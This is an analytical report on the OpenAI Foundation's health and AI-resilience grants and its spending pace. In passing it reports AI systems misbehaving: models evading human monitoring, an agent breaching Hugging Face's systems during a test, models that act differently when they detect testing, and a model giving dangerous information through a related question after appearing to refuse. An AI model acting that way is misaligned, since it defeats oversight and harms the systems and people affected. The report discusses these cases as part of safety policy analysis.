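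This is probably the best fit for AI among the health grants, because the problem is narrow and researchers can measure the answer and quickly spot a bad prediction. OMSF's *OpenADMET*, a project description by the nonprofit that administers it, attributes more than half of drug development failures to ADMET problems, though OMSF is an interested party. Even if that estimate is correct, better ADMET predictions will not make a drug work if it reaches the brain safely but acts on the wrong target, as seems to have happened often with Alzheimer's.

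OpenADMET predates the OpenAI Foundation's grant. It lists earlier funding from the Gates Foundation, the software company Schrödinger and the US government health research agency ARPA-H, and it has already held a first competition.

#### CTD Commons

When a company develops a drug, it compiles its findings for regulators in a Common Technical Document, or CTD. This covers animal safety tests, manufacturing and often correspondence with the FDA, the US drug regulator. If the drug fails, the company usually files the document away and publishes only a small part of what it learned, so another company may later repeat the same mistake.

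CTD Commons will try to obtain these documents from failed or shelved projects and publish them. Its leading organiser is Josh Morrison, president of the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The project could be valuable in Alzheimer's research, where more than 100 drugs have entered trials since 2000 and almost all have failed or had unacceptable side effects. AI could help researchers search thousands of pages for patterns, but persuading companies to hand over the documents will be harder. Mahajan and Trefethen say only that CTD Commons will "test the possibility" of doing this, so it could fail completely.

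#### Cancer vaccine data

The University of North Carolina will collect data for personalised cancer vaccines. A tumour's mutations produce abnormal protein fragments, and some of these appear on the surface of its cells, where the immune system can recognise them. A vaccine can train immune cells to attack those fragments. Researchers read the tumour's genes and use software to predict which fragments will appear, because checking directly is difficult and expensive.

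The predictions are often poor. Suppose software picks 20 fragments for a patient's vaccine, but only eight are on the surface of the tumour, and the patient's immune system reacts strongly to only three of those. The other 17 are largely wasted. UNC will measure the fragments on the surface and the immune reaction for hundreds of tumours of several types. It will then train AI models on the measurements to choose better fragments.

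ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026) reports that researchers will also compare several vaccine formulations in trials on patients with triple-negative breast cancer. These trials will measure immune responses, so they may not show whether patients live longer. The field is moving quickly. *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts* (Steenhuysen, 2026) reports that researchers presented more than 130 studies on such vaccines at one cancer conference in June.

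#### Connected, scarce and direct data

Mahajan and Trefethen's preference for connected, direct and scarce data helps to explain these choices. The UNC data will be connected because they follow each tumour from its mutations to its surface and then to the immune reaction. They will also be direct, in the ordinary sense of the word, because UNC will measure things that others only predict. CTDs from failed drugs are scarce.

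The categories are broad, but they would probably exclude a large new collection of ordinary gene sequences, however useful, because scientists already have many such sequences and they capture only one step of a disease. Mahajan and Trefethen also want the data to be widely accessible, with protection for patients' privacy. These aims will sometimes conflict, because detailed records of a person's genes and illnesses are hard to anonymise fully.

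### What each recipient gets

| Recipient | Area | Amount made public |
|---|---|---|
| Arc Institute, Institute for Protein Design, Mass General Brigham, EvE Bio, UCSF and Harvard Medical School (the six probable recipients) | Alzheimer's | More than $100 million between them |
| UNC | Public data | $40 million |
| OpenADMET, CTD Commons and others the Foundation did not name | Public data | More than $85 million between them |
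| None announced | High-burden diseases | None |
| Common Health Coalition | Hepatitis C, outside the health programme | $100 million |

UNC's cancer centre said it had received its $40 million grant, which suggests a signed agreement, though perhaps not that all the money has arrived. None of the six Alzheimer's institutions is known to have published the size of its grant. Trefethen had hoped to finalise these grants in April, but Inside Philanthropy still described them as forthcoming on 23 June. By August the OpenAI Foundation was describing its support for Alzheimer's work in the present tense, so it had probably signed at least some of the grants.

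The Foundation's community fund has also supported some health organisations. One is OCHIN, which helps clinics at more than 2,200 sites use digital tools. The Foundation says OCHIN is starting a national programme to bring AI to health workers. Like the hepatitis C grant, this support comes from outside the health programme.

The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend more on Alzheimer's. *Head of AI for Alzheimer's*, another of its job advertisements, describes spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on the disease over time. Even $900 million would be less than 4% of the $25 billion, so the Foundation will have to spend much more of its health money on other things.

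### Whether AI makes these diseases tractable

Trefethen describes AI as "uniquely suited" to the complexity of Alzheimer's, because it can combine symptoms, blood tests, genetic data and drug experiments. Costa similarly argues that researchers have too much data, locked up in separate institutions, and too few experts to make sense of it. NVIDIA sells the chips that AI runs on, so it benefits if people believe this, but the complaint about separate institutions is reasonable.

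Merck's verubecestat lowered amyloid as intended, but patients with Alzheimer's got no better. Merck's scientists had misjudged what lowering amyloid would achieve in people who were already ill, and they learned this only from a large trial. Two newer drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, do slow the disease, though only modestly. A good causal map might have warned Merck in advance, which is the best argument for Arc's project. The map has to be based on new experiments, because the existing data left room for this mistake.

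Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* argued in April that medical breakthroughs come from years of work by scientists, clinicians and patients, and come faster with money. It praised the Foundation for putting a dollar figure on its work and paying people to do experiments, but was less impressed by the language about AI in four of the five layers.

The Foundation agrees with much of this, since its case for public data is that medicine needs new observations. Trefethen recommended a blog post on why it is hard for AI to make progress in medicine. OpenAI was also cautious when it launched a model for life scientists in April, stressing that the model would not replace expert judgement or real-world validation, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The head of Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla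 Chan, has also called for a shared base of open data. In Time's *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026), he credited the success of AI models of proteins to the huge amounts of data used to build them.

The critics and the Foundation disagree more about how to describe the grants than about the grants themselves. Most of the money goes to measurement, which is what the critics wanted. Scientists will still have the measurements even if AI turns out to be less useful than Trefethen hopes.

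#### Trials are the larger bottleneck

New data and better models can improve the drugs that enter trials, but the trials remain slow and usually end in failure. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical pass rates for each phase, based on FDA figures. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which tests safety, 33% pass phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 25% to 30% pass phase 3, which tests it on many more patients. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering trials a 6% or 7% chance of passing all three phases.

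If AI doubled the pass rate in phase 2 to 66%, the overall chance of success would also double, to between 12% and 14%, and about seven in eight drugs would still fail. That improvement is still hypothetical, and no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, was awaiting a decision expected in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

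The Foundation has paid for few trials so far. A phase 3 trial in Alzheimer's can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than the whole first round of Alzheimer's grants. The $25 billion commitment could make a real difference here. At $400 million each, half of it would pay for about 30 trials, including trials of off-patent drugs that no company would fund. It would be a pity if the Foundation spent ten years finding promising treatments and then left others to pay for testing them.

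### When results could come

No scientific results from these grants were publicly known by early December 2026, when the oldest grants were only about eight months old. Trefethen had warned that some experiments would fail.

The datasets will probably be ready first. OpenADMET and EvE Bio could publish useful measurements within a year or two, and a blind competition would quickly show whether AI models were getting better at using them. A trial of lithium orotate could give an answer a few years after it starts.

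New drugs will take much longer. If Arc found a good target in 2028 and researchers spent three years designing a drug and testing it in animals, trials could begin in 2031. The three phases take roughly two to seven years, and Alzheimer's drugs tend to take closer to seven because the disease progresses slowly. If the drug was one of the few that worked, patients might get it in the late 2030s. For comparison, AlphaFold2's breakthrough in predicting protein structures came almost 50 years after scientists began collecting its training data, in the Protein Data Bank, in 1971. Mahajan and Trefethen write only that the drug projects now using such predictions will "likely" benefit patients.

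The hepatitis C grant could help patients much sooner. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*, the coalition aims to double cure rates within two years and will expand from four states or localities to eight. The grant is outside the Foundation's programme for curing diseases, but if the coalition succeeds, it will be the Foundation's first measurable success against a disease.

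## What the AI resilience programme funds

As of 1 October 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for signs of new pandemics, seems to be the only publicly known recipient of a Foundation grant for AI resilience. It received $17.2 million. Zaremba wrote in June that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, so most of that money has no publicly known recipient. The programme's aims are much better documented, although they have changed since October 2025.

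### How the heading changed

The original heading was "Technical solutions to AI resilience", and Taylor listed no specific areas under it. An Associated Press report in Newsday that December defined resilience in its own words as "ways to minimize the risks of these technologies".

In March 2026 Taylor named three areas: children and young people, biosecurity, and AI model safety. He said the Foundation would start where concerns were "already apparent" and early work could make a real difference. He did not list cybersecurity, although he had used it to explain the idea of AI resilience the previous October.

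In June, Zaremba put model safety back on the list, alongside biology, cybersecurity and AI's impact on young people. He described it in more alarming terms than Taylor, who had wanted AI systems to be "safer by default", which could cover anything from bad medical advice to a model that resists being switched off. Zaremba wanted to "solidify humanity's control of the models we create", and warned that models could break out, deceive people and pursue goals nobody had given them.

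The programme's scope was still unsettled in August, when the OpenAI Foundation advertised for a model safety officer and included "the future of the economy" in the resilience team's work, even though it had launched economic futures as a separate programme. Its home page still uses a version of the original wording, "practical technical solutions", which poorly describes research on how teenagers use chatbots.

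### The argument from fire and electricity

Zaremba justifies the programme by comparing AI to other "general purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions that reshape a whole society, such as fire, the printing press, electricity and the internet. Each brought serious dangers along with its benefits, and people made it safer by gradually building protections and institutions around it.

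People used fire to keep warm and cook food, but it also burned down their cities. In response, they introduced fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. These protections work in layers. If a kitchen catches fire, a fire-resistant wall slows the flames, and a nearby hydrant helps the fire department put them out before they reach the next house.

Electricity followed a similar path. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and killed workers and bystanders, and cities debated whether to give it up. Instead, manufacturers insulated wires and added circuit breakers, Underwriters Laboratories began testing products, and the National Electrical Code set rules for wiring. Public money brought power to places that private companies had neglected.

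Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of aligning AI systems with people's intentions, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". He also thinks society has to build resilience to AI much faster than it did to fire, which took millennia, or to electricity, which took decades, because AI is changing within years.

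He made the first point more bluntly in his interview with Heath. After saying that even the safest models would not stop people losing their work, he said, "There is no way to align fire." For example, a translation model that does exactly what a publisher asks can still put the publisher's translators out of work, and better alignment would not help them.

### The four areas

#### Biology

AI that helps scientists design medicines could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. SecureBio, which monitors for outbreaks and tests AI models for this risk, reports that the best models now outscore every human expert it has tested on questions in that expert's own field. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus in a laboratory, so these scores may overstate the immediate danger, but they have clearly been rising.

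Zaremba wants to prioritise defences that work against any pathogen, because nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. An air filter in a classroom, for example, can trap airborne particles carrying measles, flu or a virus that nobody has seen before. A vaccine is more powerful, but scientists have to identify the virus before they can design one.

He divides the work into prevention, detection and defence. Prevention means making the expertise, equipment and materials for a biological weapon harder to get. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order could check its customers and the sequences they request. Detection means noticing an outbreak early, and defence includes protective equipment, medical treatments and clean air.

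The SecureBio grant funds pathogen detection. Blueprint Biosecurity's call for research proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, explains that most disease monitoring depends on patients with recognisable symptoms or on tests for particular pathogens. An engineered virus might escape both. SecureBio instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the genetic material of everything in a sample.

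Its staff and partners collect wastewater and nasal swabs, extract the DNA and RNA, and prepare them for a sequencing machine, which reads billions of short fragments. Software looks for suspicious fragments, such as a piece of a known virus joined to a sequence that does not belong there, and an AI system helps analyse what the software flags. The method needs so many fragments because most are irrelevant. According to Blueprint Biosecurity, one type of bacterial RNA often makes up more than 60% of what researchers sequence from wastewater.

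At the time of the grant, SecureBio needed fourteen days to get from a sample to a result it could act on. It plans to cut this to three days within a year. If infections in an outbreak doubled every four days, and the slower system raised the alarm after 10,000 people had caught the virus, the faster one would have raised it after about 1,500.

Most of the improvement should come from ordinary operational work, such as transporting samples faster, automating their preparation and using more computers at busy times. SecureBio will also extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities and increase its sequencing to 80 billion pairs of readings a week. Its laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but has been processing far fewer because the supplies are expensive. The grant is unusually easy to judge because outsiders should be able to ask SecureBio, by the second half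 of 2027, whether the process takes three days.

Even a successful project would not protect a whole country, which SecureBio says would take significantly more money and effort. It says the grant should show other philanthropists and governments what a national system would cost. An early warning is also useful only if people respond to it with masks, clean air or treatments, which the Foundation may or may not be funding.

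#### Cybersecurity

AI models can find weaknesses in software and write programs that exploit them, so attacks need fewer skilled people than before. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair the weaknesses first. Large companies can afford to do this, but Zaremba expects to put significant resources into organisations that cannot and would otherwise take too long to get good AI defences.

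A small town's water utility, for example, might have one person looking after its computers. An attacker with an AI agent could search the utility's systems for flaws all night, while that employee still has a backlog of updates from last year. A grant could pay a nonprofit to scan the systems of several hundred utilities, write the repairs and help install them. Installation is probably the hardest step, because somebody has to check that a repair does not shut down the pumps.

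Zaremba also wants to prepare for security problems that would come with AGI, though he doesn't describe them. Another of the OpenAI Foundation's job advertisements for the resilience programme, *Program Director, Formal Methods*, gives a clue to the longer-term plans. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program will always behave as specified. Ordinary testing only catches the mistakes that testers think to look for, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. For example, a proof could show that a pump controller rejects every command without a valid password, although that wouldn't help if someone stole the password.

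No Foundation grant for cybersecurity seems to be publicly known as of October 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describe the company's own offers to defenders, which are separate from the Foundation's commitment.

#### AI model safety

In biology and cybersecurity, Zaremba worries mostly about people misusing AI. Model safety also covers AI systems that misbehave without anyone asking them to. He writes that this becomes more important as systems act more independently and approach, then surpass, human intelligence.

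He accepts that AI companies already invest heavily in the problem, and wants the Foundation to build up work outside those companies. That means independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies are using models safely in practice, and more research on alignment. The August advertisement also lists industry standards, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, which usually means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were badly aligned.

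An independent evaluator might give a model the same task in two settings, one with obvious signs of a test and one where the model appears to be working for a real customer. If the model follows the rules only in the first, its good results in ordinary safety tests are little evidence of how it will behave in real use. An AI company could run this experiment itself, and some run similar ones, but it has an obvious interest in the result.

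#### Young people

Many young people already use AI to learn, create and talk, but no one knows much about how it affects them. Zaremba is concerned about its effects on their learning, human connection and development. The Foundation's first step in this area is to fund independent research. Zaremba hopes the findings will lead to safety standards for AI products and help schools and families decide when to use them.

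Researchers could follow 2,000 teenagers for three years, recording how they use chatbots and measuring their friendships, sleep and schoolwork. They would have to be careful about cause and effect, since some teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. The results would also describe chatbots that companies had since replaced several times. Shorter experiments, in which some teenagers use a chatbot with stricter safeguards, could give useful answers sooner.

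This area is the most awkward for anyone with ties to OpenAI. In a UC Riverside (2025) article, scientists who study developmental psychology and AI criticised the company's own grants for mental health research. They agreed that society urgently needs such research, but thought the grants were far too small and called them a "fig leaf" for a company facing lawsuits over users' deaths. The Foundation could quite easily make larger grants, but would find it harder to persuade these critics that it would fund a study likely to help the people suing OpenAI.

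### What became of the $130 million

SecureBio announced its grant in about August 2026. Given the timing, the grant probably belongs to the batch Zaremba mentioned in June. If so, it accounts for about 13% of the total, and about $113 million has no publicly known recipient. Some recipients may have announced their grants without attracting much attention, and others may still have been negotiating. But Zaremba had promised to share the grants "soon", and on 1 October the resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation's home page still led to his June essay, while the health link led to new grants from September.

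OpenAI the company also gives grants in the same areas, so it is easy to overestimate how much is known about the Foundation's programme. In August 2026 several news reports described an OpenAI grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The money came from the company, and Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* correctly attributed it to the "Sam Altman–led start-up".

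OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists NTI among 14 winners chosen from more than 400 applicants. The winners will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. An equal share of the cash would be about $71,000, less than 0.5% of SecureBio's grant. NTI will study whether countries could legally and securely share information about AI's biological risks, then design a basic system for doing so. Another winner, the Institute for Security and Technology, will work out how to recognise an AI system that is improving itself out of control, and who should respond. Both projects would fit the Foundation's resilience programme very well, so the confusion is understandable.

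| Recipient | Announced | Amount | Purpose | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | About August 2026 | $17.2 million | Faster detection of any pathogen | The Foundation |
| Other resilience grantees | Not announced by 1 October 2026 | About $113 million, if SecureBio was in the June batch | Unknown | The Foundation |
| The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research | The company |
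| NTI | 17 August 2026 | Part of $1 million, plus credits | Sharing information on AI and biological risks | The company |
| Researchers on teenagers and AI | 8 September 2026 | $5 million in total | How AI affects people aged 13 to 17 | The company |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, an international research fund. OpenAI announced its contribution to the fund as part of the company's own safety work. It announced the teenage research grants in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). The company and the Foundation both fund research on AI and young people, under similar names and with similar aims, so readers of later announcements will need to check which one is providing the money.

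#### What the SecureBio grant says about independence

SecureBio's main work with OpenAI is assessing the company's models for biological risks before their release, which is awkward for a grantee. To address this, the grant agreement restricts the money to detection work and puts no limits on what any part of SecureBio can research, publish or say. The team that tests models has separate leaders and its own budget.

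There is some evidence that the separation works. The Foundation approved SecureBio's grant even though the group's testers had criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 while the grant was still under consideration. In an assessment published in April 2026, they reported that the model would sometimes appear to refuse a dangerous question and then give much the same information by answering a closely related one.

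That is a better sign than a general promise of independence, but it is only one case, and the Foundation has not paid for the testing. SecureBio's testers also have a more direct financial tie to OpenAI, which paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment. The bigger risk may be that their reports gradually become less critical without anyone intending it, which would be very hard for an outsider to notice.

The grant also began with a personal connection. SecureBio had been talking since May 2025 to an OpenAI employee who worked on national security policy and later moved to the Foundation. This illustrates the advantage of already knowing the staff, though there was nothing improper about it and SecureBio was an obvious candidate in a small field.

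### How much goes to model safety

Mowshowitz predicted that most resilience money would go to useful work on everyday harms and little to controlling very capable AI. Knowing the share that goes to model safety would help test this, but nobody outside the Foundation can estimate it. If SecureBio's $17.2 million is part of the $130 million, the public evidence is consistent with model safety having received anything from nothing to about 87% of that total.

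Staffing weakly suggests that the share was small at first. In August the OpenAI Foundation was looking for a "founding grantmaker" for model safety, a job it described as "zero-to-one", meaning building something almost from scratch. Its advertisement on a charity jobs site gave a deadline of 30 September. A programme at that stage has probably not given away much. But Zaremba and several of his colleagues know the field well from their time at the company, and could have picked a few large grants without a specialist.

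A list of grants would narrow the range greatly, but some arguments about definitions would remain. Formal methods could count as cybersecurity or as model safety, depending on whether researchers apply them to a hospital's software or to an AI system. The planned gifts of AI access would also be hard to value. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles*, these gifts would support work in biosecurity, model safety and cybersecurity.

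Alignment research is only part of model safety, so its share would be smaller still. A grant to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions would count as model safety, but it might do nothing to give future systems the right goals.

Even a modest share could transform the field. A quarter of $130 million would be about $33 million, more than four times OpenAI's gift to The Alignment Project, which the company said helped make the project one of the largest funds dedicated to independent alignment research. If resilience eventually received $12 billion, as Mowshowitz presumed, a quarter for model safety would be $3 billion. The field might struggle to spend that much well, which is a good reason to start early and to help create new organisations, as the advertisement proposes.

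### Whether resilience gives up too much

To Heath, Zaremba's use of the word "resilience" implies that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable, something for everyone else to withstand. People prepare for earthquakes this way because they cannot prevent them, but companies choose to build more powerful AI and could build it more slowly.

Who pays for defences against AI is also a question of fairness. If an AI company releases a model that makes hacking easier, a town's water utility has to improve its defences, while the company keeps the revenue from the model. A Foundation grant might cover the utility's costs, but utilities without a grant will have to pay their own. Governments often make factories pay to clean up their own pollution, partly because this gives them a reason to pollute less, and a charity that pays for the clean-up weakens that reason.

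Zaremba replies that alignment "remains critical" and is central to the Foundation's work, but that society needs more than alignment. This is convincing as far as it goes, because an attacker could use another company's model, as Zaremba pointed out in the October livestream. SecureBio makes the same argument for defences that do not depend on any one company's safeguards. Such defences would also help against natural pandemics and human hackers, so they would be worth having even if fears about AI proved exaggerated.

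Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board is also evidence that the board takes alignment seriously. In announcing it, the Foundation credited him with foundational work on a now standard way of training AI models, in which the model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Taylor said Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen the work of the committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. The appointment is weaker evidence about the grants, because a director can oversee the company closely while most of the grants go to work other than alignment.

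But Zaremba is answering people who think alignment alone would be enough. Someone who wants companies to slow down can agree with him about the need for air filters and still object. The Foundation controls one of the leading AI companies, and a committee of its board can stop a release, so it has an influence over the technology that an ordinary charity lacks. If OpenAI paused alone, competitors would probably carry on, so the Foundation could not give the world much more time by itself. It could still use its position to press for rules that apply to all of the companies.

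Zaremba's own examples support binding rules. Building codes helped people withstand fires, but they also restricted what builders could build, and the electrical code did the same for wiring. His four areas include standards, testing and design principles, which could lead to something similar, but none covers laws that would bind AI companies. A voluntary standard for AI models would be much weaker than a building code that an inspector can enforce.

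Stronger defences might also lead AI companies to take more risks with their models. This seems a minor concern for now, because a pandemic would still be far from harmless even with SecureBio's three-day warning, and companies have legal and reputational reasons to keep their safeguards. It would become more serious if OpenAI cited the Foundation's grants to justify relaxing its own precautions.

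### Fire does not try to get past the fire department

The comparison between AI and fire has some merit, since fire can spread without anyone's help. But fire has no goals and does not adapt to the defences against it. A fire door that holds in a hundred tests will probably hold in the next similar fire, whereas a capable AI agent may look for a way around a safeguard that blocks it.

During a test in July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Astra, which OpenAI launched that September as its most advanced model, can sometimes evade human monitoring. SecureBio notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had compromised other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

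Some of the programme's defences would still work against such systems. An air filter traps a virus whether it evolved naturally or was designed by a person or an AI. A water utility that has repaired its software is harder for any attacker to break into. But a defender facing an intelligent opponent has to keep searching for gaps. SecureBio plans to do this by having its own staff and outside consultants try to defeat its detection system.

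The comparison is weakest on testing. Underwriters Laboratories can check whether a toaster overheats and assume that others of the same design will behave similarly in people's kitchens. But an AI model may well be able to tell that it is being tested, and may behave better because of it. Independent institutions would therefore need ways to detect this, and those depend on the alignment and interpretability research that Zaremba treats as one layer among several. If that research fails, a safety certificate may be poor evidence of how a model will behave in use.

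Zaremba's statement that "There is no way to align fire" therefore weakens his argument once the subject changes from jobs to systems that act on their own. People had to surround fire with protections because nobody can give it better aims, but developers can influence, however imperfectly, what an AI system tries to do. Doing so may prevent harms that no outside defence could contain. His June essay accepts that models could deceive people and pursue their own goals, so he is clearly aware of this difference, but he doesn't account for it in the analogy.

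Fire safety also came from a long series of disasters. Cities burned, people rebuilt them with wider streets and more brick, and the next fire did less damage. Zaremba recognises that AI leaves much less time for this, and concludes that society has to build its defences alongside the technology. That is good advice for dangers a society can recover from, such as a hacked utility or even a terrible pandemic. It is much less reassuring about a permanent loss of control, which would leave no chance to rebuild and which Christiano considers a real possibility.

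## How much has been approved and paid so far

By the start of December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had approved about $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars. Only part of that counts towards the $25 billion, because the Foundation also funds community groups, work on jobs, and access to health care. It had announced a total of at least $355 million through its programmes for disease and AI resilience, or 1.4% of the commitment.

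### The record since 2024

Announcing, approving and paying a grant are separate steps, and they can be years apart. If the Foundation approves $10 million for a laboratory over five years, it may pay only $2 million in the first year. Some rows in the table overlap, so adding up a column would count some money twice.

| Date | Item | Announced | Approved | Disbursed | Inside the two areas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
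| 2024 | All grants that year | – | $7.6 million | Presumably all | No |
| July 2025 | First People-First AI Fund, for community groups | $50 million | $40.5 million in December 2025, $9.5 million in spring 2026 | Not public | No |
| 28 October 2025 | The commitment itself | $25 billion | None at the time | None at the time | Yes |
| Whole of 2025 | All grants that year | – | About $41 million, nearly all from the People-First fund | Not public | Almost none |
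| 24 March 2026 | Spending expected over the next year | At least $1 billion | See last row | See last row | Partly |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's research | More than $100 million | Not public | Not public | Yes |
| 27 May 2026 | Economic futures | $250 million | Not public | Not public | Borderline |
| 1 June 2026 | AI resilience grants | More than $130 million | Probably includes SecureBio's $17.2 million | Not public | Yes |
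| Summer 2026 | Common Health Coalition, for hepatitis C | $100 million | Not public | Not public | No |
| 15 September 2026 | Public data for health | More than $125 million | Not public | UNC says it received $40 million | Yes |
| 1 October 2026 | Second People-First AI Fund | $50 million | $50 million | Not public | No |
| 1 December 2026 | All grants over the previous eight months | – | About $1 billion | Hundreds of millions | Partly |

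The table leaves out the Foundation's work with cities, on voice technology and on weather forecasts for farmers, all of which seem to fall outside health and AI resilience.

The Foundation started slowly. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment to date, but a small fraction of the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation announced its first grants towards the $25 billion in April 2026, more than five months after making the commitment.

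### Where the $1 billion figure comes from

In March 2026, Taylor said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. That figure is separate from the $1 billion it has approved.

Fortune ran Beaty's report on Taylor's figure under a headline that made the whole sum sound like help for people who lose their jobs to AI, though the article also mentions health research and children's mental health. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would invest "more than $1 billion" over "the next year". Taken literally, that would move the deadline from March to June 2027, but he was probably repeating Taylor's phrase.

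The second figure comes from the New York Times report of 1 December. Chinese news sites summarised the report three days later, but they differ on who supplied the number. 东方财富网's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) gives it straight after a statement from a Foundation spokesperson. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026) attributes it to the Foundation's tax return. The return can't be the source, because it covers 2025 and the figure covers eight months of 2026. The spokesperson is the likelier source, which would make this the Foundation's own count. Outsiders will be able to check it when the 2026 return comes out.

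The eight months before 1 December began at the start of April, about a week after Taylor's note, so the Foundation approved in eight months what he had expected it to invest in twelve. If approving a grant counts as investing, the Foundation met his goal almost four months early. If the money has to reach the recipients, it still had until late March 2027 to pay the remaining several hundred million dollars.

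Even on the stricter reading, this is a good sign. The $1 billion is the only large sum for which the Foundation has set both an amount and a deadline, and it seems on track to meet that deadline.

The programmes announced since April account for most of the approvals. Alzheimer's, resilience and health data come to at least $355 million. Economic futures adds $250 million, the Common Health Coalition $100 million and the second People-First fund $50 million, for a total of at least $755 million. That leaves about $245 million unexplained. Some of it may have gone to programmes whose funding was announced as "more than" a round number, and some may be for work missing from the table or for grants the Foundation hasn't announced. The unexplained amount would be larger if the Foundation had approved only part of the economic futures money.

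### What counts towards the $25 billion

#### Economic futures

*Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba, 2026) announced $250 million to help people stay economically secure as AI changes the economy. This is the largest borderline item, and one reason to count it is that the head of AI resilience co-wrote the announcement.

Zaremba calls the economic work part of the resilience agenda, but the Foundation runs it as a separate programme, so the simplest reading is that the $250 million doesn't count towards the $25 billion. If it did, the announced total would rise from $355 million to $605 million, or 2.4% of the commitment.

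The Foundation may spend some of the $250 million on its own projects rather than on grants to other organisations. Siddarth and Zaremba say the money will pay for "grants, partnerships, and direct work".

#### The People-First AI Fund

The two People-First rounds are easier to classify. OpenAI promised the first $50 million in July 2025, on the advice of a temporary commission. That was three months before the $25 billion announcement. The 208 groups in the first wave received about $195,000 each on average.

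The second $50 million went to 163 groups, an average of about $307,000 each. It supports community services, the arts and local journalism. The Nashville Jazz Workshop, for example, plans to make its archive of concerts searchable. These grants may well be a good use of money, but they have nothing to do with curing diseases or withstanding the risks of AI. The OpenAI Foundation still counts them towards the $1 billion.

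#### The likely range

The $355 million is a minimum, and the true amount could be considerably higher. Of the roughly $1 billion the Foundation has approved, at least $150 million was for the Common Health Coalition and the second People-First round. That leaves at most $850 million for the two areas, or 3.4% of the commitment. If the Foundation has also approved all the money for economic futures, the maximum falls to $600 million, or 2.4%.

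The Foundation has probably approved between 1.4% and 3.4% of the $25 billion. It has paid out less, but outsiders can't tell how much less because the "hundreds of millions" figure covers all its programmes.

### Spending by the company

As with the grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it is easy to credit the Foundation with money that came from the company.

The company, not the Foundation, is providing the $1 billion cyberdefence effort that The Straits Times reported in September 2026, mainly as subsidised access to its own AI models. This is the effort most easily confused with the Foundation's funding, because the amount is the same as the Foundation's first-year figure and cybersecurity is one of the four areas of the resilience programme. Adding it to the Foundation's $355 million would give almost $1.4 billion, nearly four times the correct total.

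Subsidised access is also worth less than the same amount in cash. Suppose a hospital receives $100,000 worth of access for $20,000. The company gives up only the cost of running the models, plus whatever the hospital would otherwise have paid, though it may describe this as an $80,000 contribution. The hospital can't use the $80,000 to hire someone to install the repairs.

The company's cash gifts are much smaller. Its gifts for alignment research, research on teenagers and policy ideas total $13.5 million. In November 2026 it added $2 million for an international research network on children and AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative or inconclusive results. The four gifts total $15.5 million, less than the Foundation's single grant to SecureBio. The company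 also offers credits for policy research and biosecurity work, which also count as company giving.

None of this counts towards the $25 billion, which is a commitment by the Foundation.

### How long $25 billion would take

If the Foundation put $1 billion a year into disease and resilience alone, it would take 25 years to reach $25 billion. But these two areas make up only about 47% of the $755 million in programmes announced since April. If they received that share of $1 billion a year, reaching $25 billion would take about 53 years.

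The actual pace in 2026 was a little faster, because the Foundation approved its $1 billion in eight months. The table shows how long the $25 billion commitment would take at several steady rates.

| Yearly amount for the two areas | Where the figure comes from | Years to reach $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.53 billion | $355 million in eight months, the announced minimum | 47 |
| $1 billion | Taylor's first-year figure, if it all went to the two areas | 25 |
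| $1.28 billion | $850 million in eight months, the most it can have approved | 20 |
| $2.5 billion | What a ten-year schedule requires | 10 |
| $8.4 billion | 5% of $167 billion | 3 |

A new organisation is unlikely to spend at a steady rate, though. If the Foundation spent $500 million on the two areas in its first full year and increased this by a third every year, its spending would total $25 billion after ten years, with about $6.7 billion in the last year. The 2026 figures are therefore compatible with a ten-year schedule if spending keeps growing quickly.

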